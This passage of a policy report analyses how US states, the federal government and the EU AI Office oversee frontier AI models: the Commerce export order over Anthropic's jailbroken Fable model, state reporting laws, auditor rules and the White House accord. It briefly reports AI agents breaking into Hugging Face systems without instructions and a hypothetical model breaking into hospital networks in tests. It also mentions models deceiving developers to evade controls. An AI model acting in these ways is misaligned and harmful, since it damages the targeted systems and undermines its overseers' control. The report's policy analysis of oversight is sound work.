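If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. The jailbreak of the hypothetical model Osprey would score high because it used a previously unknown flaw. The criteria are sensible, but developers are writing them for their own products, and the proposal sets no score at which a model must be withdrawn.

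### The likely legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control exports of civilian technology that has military uses. Commerce's export-control office, BIS, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and information as well as goods. BIS usually works from a public list of controlled items, but it can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no draft rule or public comment.

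BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June letter was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One, section 744.22 of the regulations, concerns exports that could support military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order applied equally to a user in Canada, and Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

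The other provision, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the provision's interagency and public-notice process.

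The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. This rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American company that shows controlled designs to a German engineer on a work visa in San Francisco has exported them to Germany under the rule. The rule doesn't apply to engineers who are permanent residents (green card holders).

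### Whether remote use of a model is an export

Fable's users send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. To call this an export, Commerce has to identify what crosses the border, and there are three possibilities.

| What Commerce might control | When a foreign person receives it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | When someone copies or handles them, as some Anthropic staff do | Ordinary users never receive them |
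| The outputs | Each time the model answers | Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items |
| Access to the running model | Unclear, since the model stays on the server | BIS has long treated remote services as outside its rules |

The weights fit export law best because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put some weights on the control list, but Commerce rescinded it in May 2025. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on Fable's weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

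The argument about outputs relies on the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some hacking tools are controlled items, so a working attack script might qualify, and sending it to a user abroad would clearly release it. Rozenshtein thinks the government could at least make this argument. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but didn't identify any outputs or controlled items. A ban on the whole model also covers outputs it hasn't yet produced, most of which would be harmless. To defend such a ban, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous outputs from the rest, which the two sides dispute.

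Access is the broadest theory and the one closest to what Commerce did. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as aimed at the "mere usage" of a model. The word "release" makes this theory difficult to apply, because BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release, since it doesn't reveal the technology. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

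BIS has also held in advisory opinions since 2009 that its powers don't cover cloud services, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would extend those powers to remote access. When two senators introduced a version in December 2025, the Office of Sen. McCormick (2025) said that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access". The legislators who voted for the bill presumably think BIS lacks this power, although Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

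Commerce could reply that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. With effort, an expert can work back from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse-engineering doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable one.

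Commerce's case on access therefore looks weak, especially for foreign nationals inside the United States. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

Not every export lawyer agrees. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, because export law has always covered intangible technology and a cautious official would stop the transfer before arguing about the merits. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) adds that courts give the government wide leeway on national security.

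A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. If no court rules, Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer, which would not know whether the letter was valid.

### The order as enforcement

No other US body that deals with frontier models could have acted so quickly, because CAISI and the NSA both depend on developers' cooperation. By the government's account, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model without success, but the letter got it withdrawn in under five hours. Criminal violations of the 2018 Act carry up to 20 years in prison, so an executive would be unwise to defy the order in the hope of winning the legal argument later.

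The order was poorly targeted because it restricted access by nationality, while a jailbreak works the same for everyone. The public lost access only because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality. With that ability, it could lawfully have kept Fable open to every American, including criminals, without fixing the jailbreak. Another developer with better identity checks might comply with the same order and leave most of the danger in place.

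Commerce also had no published standard. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Developers can't measure their own models against that rule. The four House members asked Commerce whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether other public models had the ability that worried it. Officials seem to have compared the underlying models, while Anthropic compared what each model produced when given Amazon's prompts. A good test would do both by measuring what people can get out of each model with the best known bypass.

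Anthropic also had no hearing. Acting before a hearing can be right in an emergency, but other emergency regimes provide one soon afterwards. If the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate on emergency grounds, the airline can ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has five days to answer. The 2018 Act provides nothing comparable for an "is informed" letter. It exempts BIS from most of the general law on agency procedure and court review, so a company challenging an order has to argue that it is unconstitutional or beyond the agency's powers. Anthropic negotiated instead, and to resume, it had to satisfy the same officials who had shut it down.

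Anthropic's customers had no warning either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that might send requests to the models and to work out which foreign employees could reach them.

In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. The order may also harm safety by making companies more wary of reporting jailbreaks they find. Amazon reported a possible weakness, and a day later Anthropic, in which it had invested billions, lost its best product.

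Within 18 days, the order had led Anthropic to introduce a new classifier and promise the government earlier access to its models and safeguards. If the bypass was as serious as officials say, this was a good outcome for fairly little disruption. Anthropic says the bypass was minor, in which case the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people because of something Haiku could also do. The public evidence so far favours Anthropic's account, but it does not include the NSA's assessment.

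### Consumer law, procurement and computer crime

The government has other powers it could use against a developer, but none works as quickly as an export control, and each covers only part of the problem.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has begun investigating AI developers. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and a court can enforce these demands, so the FTC could obtain a test report that a developer had never shown CAISI.

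The FTC can gather information under its consumer-protection powers, but to go further it has to show that a company acted deceptively or unfairly. Deception is probably the easier charge for a frontier model. If Northgate advertised Osprey's safeguards as unbreakable after its own tester had broken them, the FTC would have a good case. Unfairness is harder to prove before a model has hurt anyone, because the practice has to cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

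The FTC can then seek an order that restricts the product. In 2023, for example, it reached a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. But such cases often take years, and the FTC can't require a developer to get its approval before a release.

The Pentagon's power comes from its role as a customer. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The designation bars the armed forces from using the models and bars defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

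Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Some lawyers predicted in March that it wouldn't survive, but Forecast International reported that it was still in force in mid-June and that litigation was continuing.

A designation like this can cost a developer a lot of business, but it can't take a model off the market or make anyone add a safeguard. Under the designation, hospitals and hackers could have kept using Fable. Such a designation also doesn't depend on a test result. One of the procurement laws that allow these exclusions concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, which has little to do with a supplier that wants to limit how the military uses its product. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) notes that by June the government was treating Anthropic as too dangerous for the government to use, and Anthropic's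 models as too dangerous for foreigners.

Criminal law covers the attack itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If someone used Osprey to break into a hospital, prosecutors could charge that person and get a warrant for Northgate's logs. They would struggle to charge Northgate, because they would have to prove that somebody there intended the break-in or knowingly helped with it.

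The law is even harder to apply when a model breaks in without instructions, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Prosecutors can't charge a model, and an engineer who sets up a test carelessly hasn't intended to access anyone's computer. The hospital could also sue under the Act for its losses, but it would have much the same trouble proving intent. The Act also wouldn't require Northgate to test Osprey before release, show anyone the results or wait while the hospital fixed its network.

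## State filings and private audits in the United States

Some states make frontier developers publish and file safety information, and the White House has persuaded six companies to promise internal controls and outside audits. In both arrangements, someone other than the government runs the tests. A state attorney general can sue a company for breaking its reporting duties, but no state office can block a model's release because of a bad test result. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports its findings to the company's board.

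### What the states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in the 2023 executive order. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

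New York's RAISE Act follows much the same design.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | A safety framework and information about new models |
| What they file | Reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
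| Who receives the filings | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Role of that office | Must review developers' incident reports | Oversees developers and reports annually, but doesn't approve releases |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
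| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and brought the text close to California's law. The ban would have let a court rule on whether a model was too dangerous to release, which neither state's law now allows.

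Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), while California and New York do not. Congress could still override all three states' laws. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, has a section on "federalization" of state laws on model development.

### How much California would learn about Osprey

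If Northgate counts as a large developer, California officials would learn about Osprey's 14 break-ins mainly by reading the company's website. By the day of release, Northgate would have to publish a transparency report there that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It could redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it would have to describe what it had removed and keep the full text for five years.

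The break-ins might not belong in the report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help from the model with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons is enough, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal told Osprey to attack a hospital and walked away, the attack might meet this condition, but it probably wouldn't if the criminal guided Osprey step by step. This distinction is odd, since the hospital suffers the same damage either way.

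California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares the state for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, gets confidential summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models. Developers send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries could give the state some warning about Osprey if Northgate's staff use it before launch, but the law doesn't require the office to assess them.

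The office does have to review developers' reports of a "critical safety incident", although the law doesn't define what a review involves or what should follow. Developers below the revenue threshold must also send these reports. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) notes that members of the public can also report incidents.

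Osprey's test results wouldn't count as an incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts even without an injury, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. By this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, since nobody seems to have been physically hurt.

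The Institute for Security and Technology compares the same phrase in a federal proposal with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report. A company that isn't sure whether an event meets the definition will be tempted to decide that it need not report it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the attorney general or the emergency office may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. A report could therefore reach CAISI, whose staff are better able to judge it, but nobody has to send it there. The reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders can't easily check how well the office reviews them.

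The most demanding part of SB 53 is probably the duty on large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If Northgate promises not to release a model that breaks into a hospital network more than 20% of the time, the attorney general has a case if it releases its model Osprey after a 35% result. If Northgate promises only to "consider" the result, the attorney general has little to sue over, so developers have a reason to keep their promises vague. Northgate could also weaken its framework just before the launch, because it has 30 days after making a change to publish it and the reasons for it.

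Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* puts the maximum fine at $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A lawsuit that exposed a false safety claim would probably cost them more in lost customers. An attorney general would more likely hear about such a claim from an employee, and is unlikely to discover it by testing the model. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers or violations and lets them sue a company that retaliates.

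The law therefore does more to prevent dishonesty than to prevent dangerous releases. A developer can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Researchers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks and notice when a company drops a promise. But if Northgate accurately reports that Osprey is dangerous, and Northgate's framework allows the release, it has complied with the law.

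### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the firms that audit AI. SB 813 creates an official designation for auditors, the "independent verification organization". The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for the designation and procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. An auditor may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

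No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on relevant changes in their governance and funding. They don't have to submit the audits themselves, so California might not learn what an auditor found at Northgate.

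The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, which gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a model if a designated private body had certified the model. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. The change seems wise, because immunity would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to a developer.

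The enacted law also dropped a state commission, which is a more regrettable loss. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version of the bill set up the commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced standards for safety. Under the enacted law, the agency will consult working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but its task is mainly to decide who is a good auditor, leaving open what counts as a safe model.

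The other law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who sells a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029 only auditors on a state register may offer or conduct one. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets several rules on independence:

- An auditor can't take the job if it has a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
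- It can't audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- It can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit.

Earlier versions of AB 1405 banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted ban ends when the audit does, so an auditor could sign a report on Osprey on Friday and apply to Northgate on Monday. An auditor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. A longer ban would have made it harder to recruit auditors, since the developers employ many of the people with the right skills, but a ban of a few months would probably have been worth that difficulty.

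The auditor's report to the company must describe any deficiencies, suggest fixes where appropriate, and state what the auditor couldn't see or didn't assess. The auditor keeps its evidence for at least 10 years. If someone complains about an auditor, the agency may investigate. After giving the auditor a chance to respond, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

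AB 1405 may not apply to the most important tests. It would probably cover an audit of whether Northgate follows its SB 53 framework. But a firm that measures only whether Osprey can break into hospitals isn't obviously checking compliance with state law, so it might not have to register.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

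1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
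4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. The accord also names no auditors and sets no detailed technical standards for what they should test.

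The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text in which the companies accept that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring compare the accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023. The new accord has a more specific structure, and an outsider could at least find out whether a company has hired an auditor or formed a committee, though it is much harder to find out whether the auditor is any good.

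On 3 December administration officials met the companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and the White House announced a timetable. CNA reports these dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

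Oddly, the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. An auditor could help improve a draft, but if it wrote part of the standards, it would later be checking its own work, which AB 1405 forbids for covered audits in California.

The reported timetable includes no government check on any of this. The companies don't have to send the auditor's report to CAISI or anyone else in government, and a committee of each company's own board reviews compliance. Officials can presumably ask about progress at another meeting. The FTC might be able to act if a company advertised an outside audit that never took place, since that could deceive customers. It would have a weaker case against a company that hired an auditor but gave it very little to look at.

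The accord's text refers to "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models, but only six companies signed it. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign it, and neither did the Chinese developers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* includes Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser,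 and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due about 1 February 2027, a day after the companies' last deadline under the accord. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the force's charter requires it to review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and then recommend ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities".

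Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The final report is also due to cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and possible harm from excessive regulation. Such a reporting duty could be broader than California's because it might include serious breaches in which nobody was hurt.

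The reported terms of the charter do not give the task force power to demand test results, set binding standards or delay a release. Officials told the Journal that it would leave risk management primarily to industry. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The president can dissolve the task force at any time, though the government might also extend it or transfer its work to an agency.

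The members do have powers through their own jobs. Ferguson's FTC can demand documents, Hegseth has excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work, and Bessent took the call from Amazon's chief executive that preceded the June export order. The force could make it easier for them to act together in the next emergency, but Northgate wouldn't know what result would lead them to act.

### Where a private audit can fail

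The accord does not stop a developer from choosing an agreeable auditor. Suppose that four firms could audit Osprey, that each has a 70% chance of objecting to the release, and that their judgments are independent. If an outside body assigned one at random, Northgate would have a 30% chance of a favourable report. If Northgate can sound out all four before choosing, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Real auditors would agree more often than this, which would narrow the gap, but the developer would still gain from choosing its own auditor.

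Payment creates a similar problem even if nobody acts dishonestly. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still worry about losing next year's contract, especially when only a handful of companies build frontier models and each one is a large part of the market. Accounting firms had this problem even though they had far more potential clients. In 2000 the firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal.

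Some of the best evidence on private audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues had auditors assigned by lottery to a random group of factories and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These changes led auditors to report much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

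The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. An inspector can also recheck a smoke reading more easily than a search for jailbreaks. Still, the experiment suggests that an auditor's incentives can change both the report and the company's behaviour.

Developers can also limit what an auditor sees. Northgate's own tester needed two days to find a jailbreak for Osprey. An auditor with one day of access might truthfully report finding none, and Northgate could quote this in its transparency report. AB 1405 would require the auditor of a covered audit to describe gaps in its access, but the audit report goes to Northgate, and the public may see only the sentence Northgate chooses to quote.

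An auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. They worked at Northgate, where the tests caught 14 break-ins, the team wrote them up and the board received the report. Even a thorough auditor could approve all of this without judging whether the company should release Osprey, which is the question a government reviewer would ask.

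An auditor that wanted to judge the model would have no agreed standard to use, so two firms could reach opposite conclusions about Osprey without either making a mistake. Northgate could also dismiss an unfavourable report as one firm's opinion.

Private audits can still be useful. Mondaq argues that developers have technical knowledge that regulators lack, and that detailed rules on every safeguard could quickly become obsolete. An auditor with good access could find careless mistakes that a company's own staff had stopped noticing. Its report would also give the board written notice of a problem, and a director who ignored it would be in a difficult position if hospitals later sued. The risk of such a lawsuit gives Northgate a reason to fix the flaw, but it could also lead the company's lawyers to keep the audit narrow.

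### Making auditors less dependent

Accrediting auditors is the mildest remedy, and California has begun work on it. Accreditation should keep out firms with no relevant skills and let the state punish serious misconduct. Congress went further with accounting after the Enron scandal. In 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register the auditors of listed companies, write auditing standards and regularly inspect the auditors' work. California's agency will rely mostly on complaints, which are a weak safeguard when the auditor and the client are both happy with a lenient report.

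The same 2002 law made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor at listed companies. Under the accord, a board committee receives the auditor's reports but isn't responsible for choosing the auditor. Adding that responsibility would cost the companies almost nothing. A larger change would have the companies pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors, as in Gujarat. Developers would probably object to strangers examining their most valuable secrets, so the body would have to choose from a short list of firms with good security.

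Embedded evaluators would improve access the most. These are outside experts who work inside a developer for months and can see its models, logs and internal discussions throughout. They could observe Osprey while Northgate was still training it, notice if the company changed the model after the final test, and see how Northgate's own staff were using it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at every operating American nuclear power plant.

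But people who spend months alongside a company's engineers may come to see problems as the engineers do. To reduce this risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs its own inspectors and moves them between plants. It can also order a plant to shut down. Evaluators whom an AI developer invites in don't have a regulator's authority behind them, and the developer could ask them to leave. At a minimum, they would need a contract that lets them report a serious danger to the government without the developer's permission.

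A supervised industry body could write the missing standard and check that companies follow it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the leading companies set up a self-regulatory body to write safety and security standards. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020 and has cited its risk management methods as a model.

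The SEC supervises such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious punishment because most brokers that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rule changes and hears appeals from members FINRA has disciplined. FINRA gets expertise and money from the industry, while the SEC can step in if the rules become too lenient.

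A body of this kind for frontier AI could move faster than Congress and pay salaries that a government agency can't match. It could set a minimum number of attempts for a cyber test, decide which safeguards must be off, and keep a list of approved auditors. The companies are already planning to meet about standards under the accord. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law that put a public agency in charge would give the companies a better defence against such claims.

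Without such a law, the companies would write their own rules. They might agree on tests that all their current models pass, or on requirements too expensive for smaller competitors to meet. If the body expelled a member, that company could go on selling its models. FINRA works partly because Congress had already given the SEC power over brokers. No federal agency has that kind of power over frontier developers, so Clayton can encourage the six companies to form a body but can't require another company to join.

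## The European AI Office

The European Commission has powers over frontier developers that US federal agencies lack. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand a developer's test results, examine the model, order the model off the EU market and fine the developer. The Commission's AI Office, which has about 125 staff, handles most of this enforcement. By early December 2026, four months after these powers took effect, their only publicly known use was to ask companies for information.

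This system assigns most of the tasks in a review to specific parties. Independent experts wrote the code of practice that serves as the standard. The developer runs the tests and hires outside evaluators to run more. The AI Office receives and assesses the results, with advice from a panel of scientists. The Commission decides on measures and fines, which the developer can challenge in the EU's courts. But the developer alone decides when to release the model.

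### Which models pose systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that concern the Commission, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The EU's scope is much broader than that of the cyber test in the US executive order.

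The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. A cluster that would need 29 days to reach the US threshold could reach the EU's in about three, so the EU threshold covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument.

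The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. This should cover models that reach the same capabilities with less computing power. A specialised biology model might still not be covered, because it may not count as general-purpose.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt it from these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

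### Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using it.
3. Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

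None of this specifies a test or a pass mark. Most of the detail comes from the July 2025 code of practice, whose safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers who sign it promise to send the AI Office three kinds of document.

| Document | Main contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the company will assess risks, what level of risk it accepts, and who is responsible | Within five business days of adopting it, which must happen at least two weeks before release |
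| Model report | Test results, safeguards, outside evaluators' reports, and why the company considers the risk acceptable | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first |
| Serious-incident report | What happened, which model was involved, and what the company did | Two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

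Signatories must update the model reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. After an incident, they send further reports every four weeks until they have resolved it, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The AI Office would learn far more from the model report about Osprey, the invented model from earlier in this report, than California would. Northgate, Osprey's developer, would have to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Osprey broke into the hospital network in 14 of 40 attempts, so there is about a one-in-ten chance that none of the five samples would show a break-in. To address this, the code also requires companies to add any logs that matter for understanding the risk, and to provide more random samples if the AI Office asks. Northgate can redact the report only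 where national security law requires it. Under this exception, a US company might have to remove its result on the NSA's classified benchmark.

Under the code, companies should also go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each company defines its own risk levels, mostly by what a model can do, and decides which level is too high. Osprey would exceed a 20% limit on successful break-ins, but it might not exceed a limit defined as "attacks a well-defended network without human help".

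Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions it has little control over and can't easily compare. She argues that providers make judgments about what counts as safe or when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose them as judgments. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices that would leave companies free to make them. Her complaint is somewhat overstated for companies that signed the code, because their frameworks and model reports must explain how they decided that a risk was acceptable. But she is right that comparison is difficult, and the public usually sees only summaries.

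### Who signed, and what the others must show

The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. When the Commission published its first list in August 2025, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

The code is voluntary, but it has become the benchmark even for companies that don't sign it. These companies still have all the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm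 represents providers in the EU, infers from those requests that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its chapters by another route.

The code is also the only benchmark available. Article 55 refers to standardised methods, but CEN and CENELEC have written no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the rules for these models already apply, unlike the postponed high-risk rules, so the AI Office has to judge test results without a harmonised standard. Experts can revise the code faster than a standards committee could finish a first edition, which helps, but a company that disputes the office's judgment can point out that no agreed test exists.

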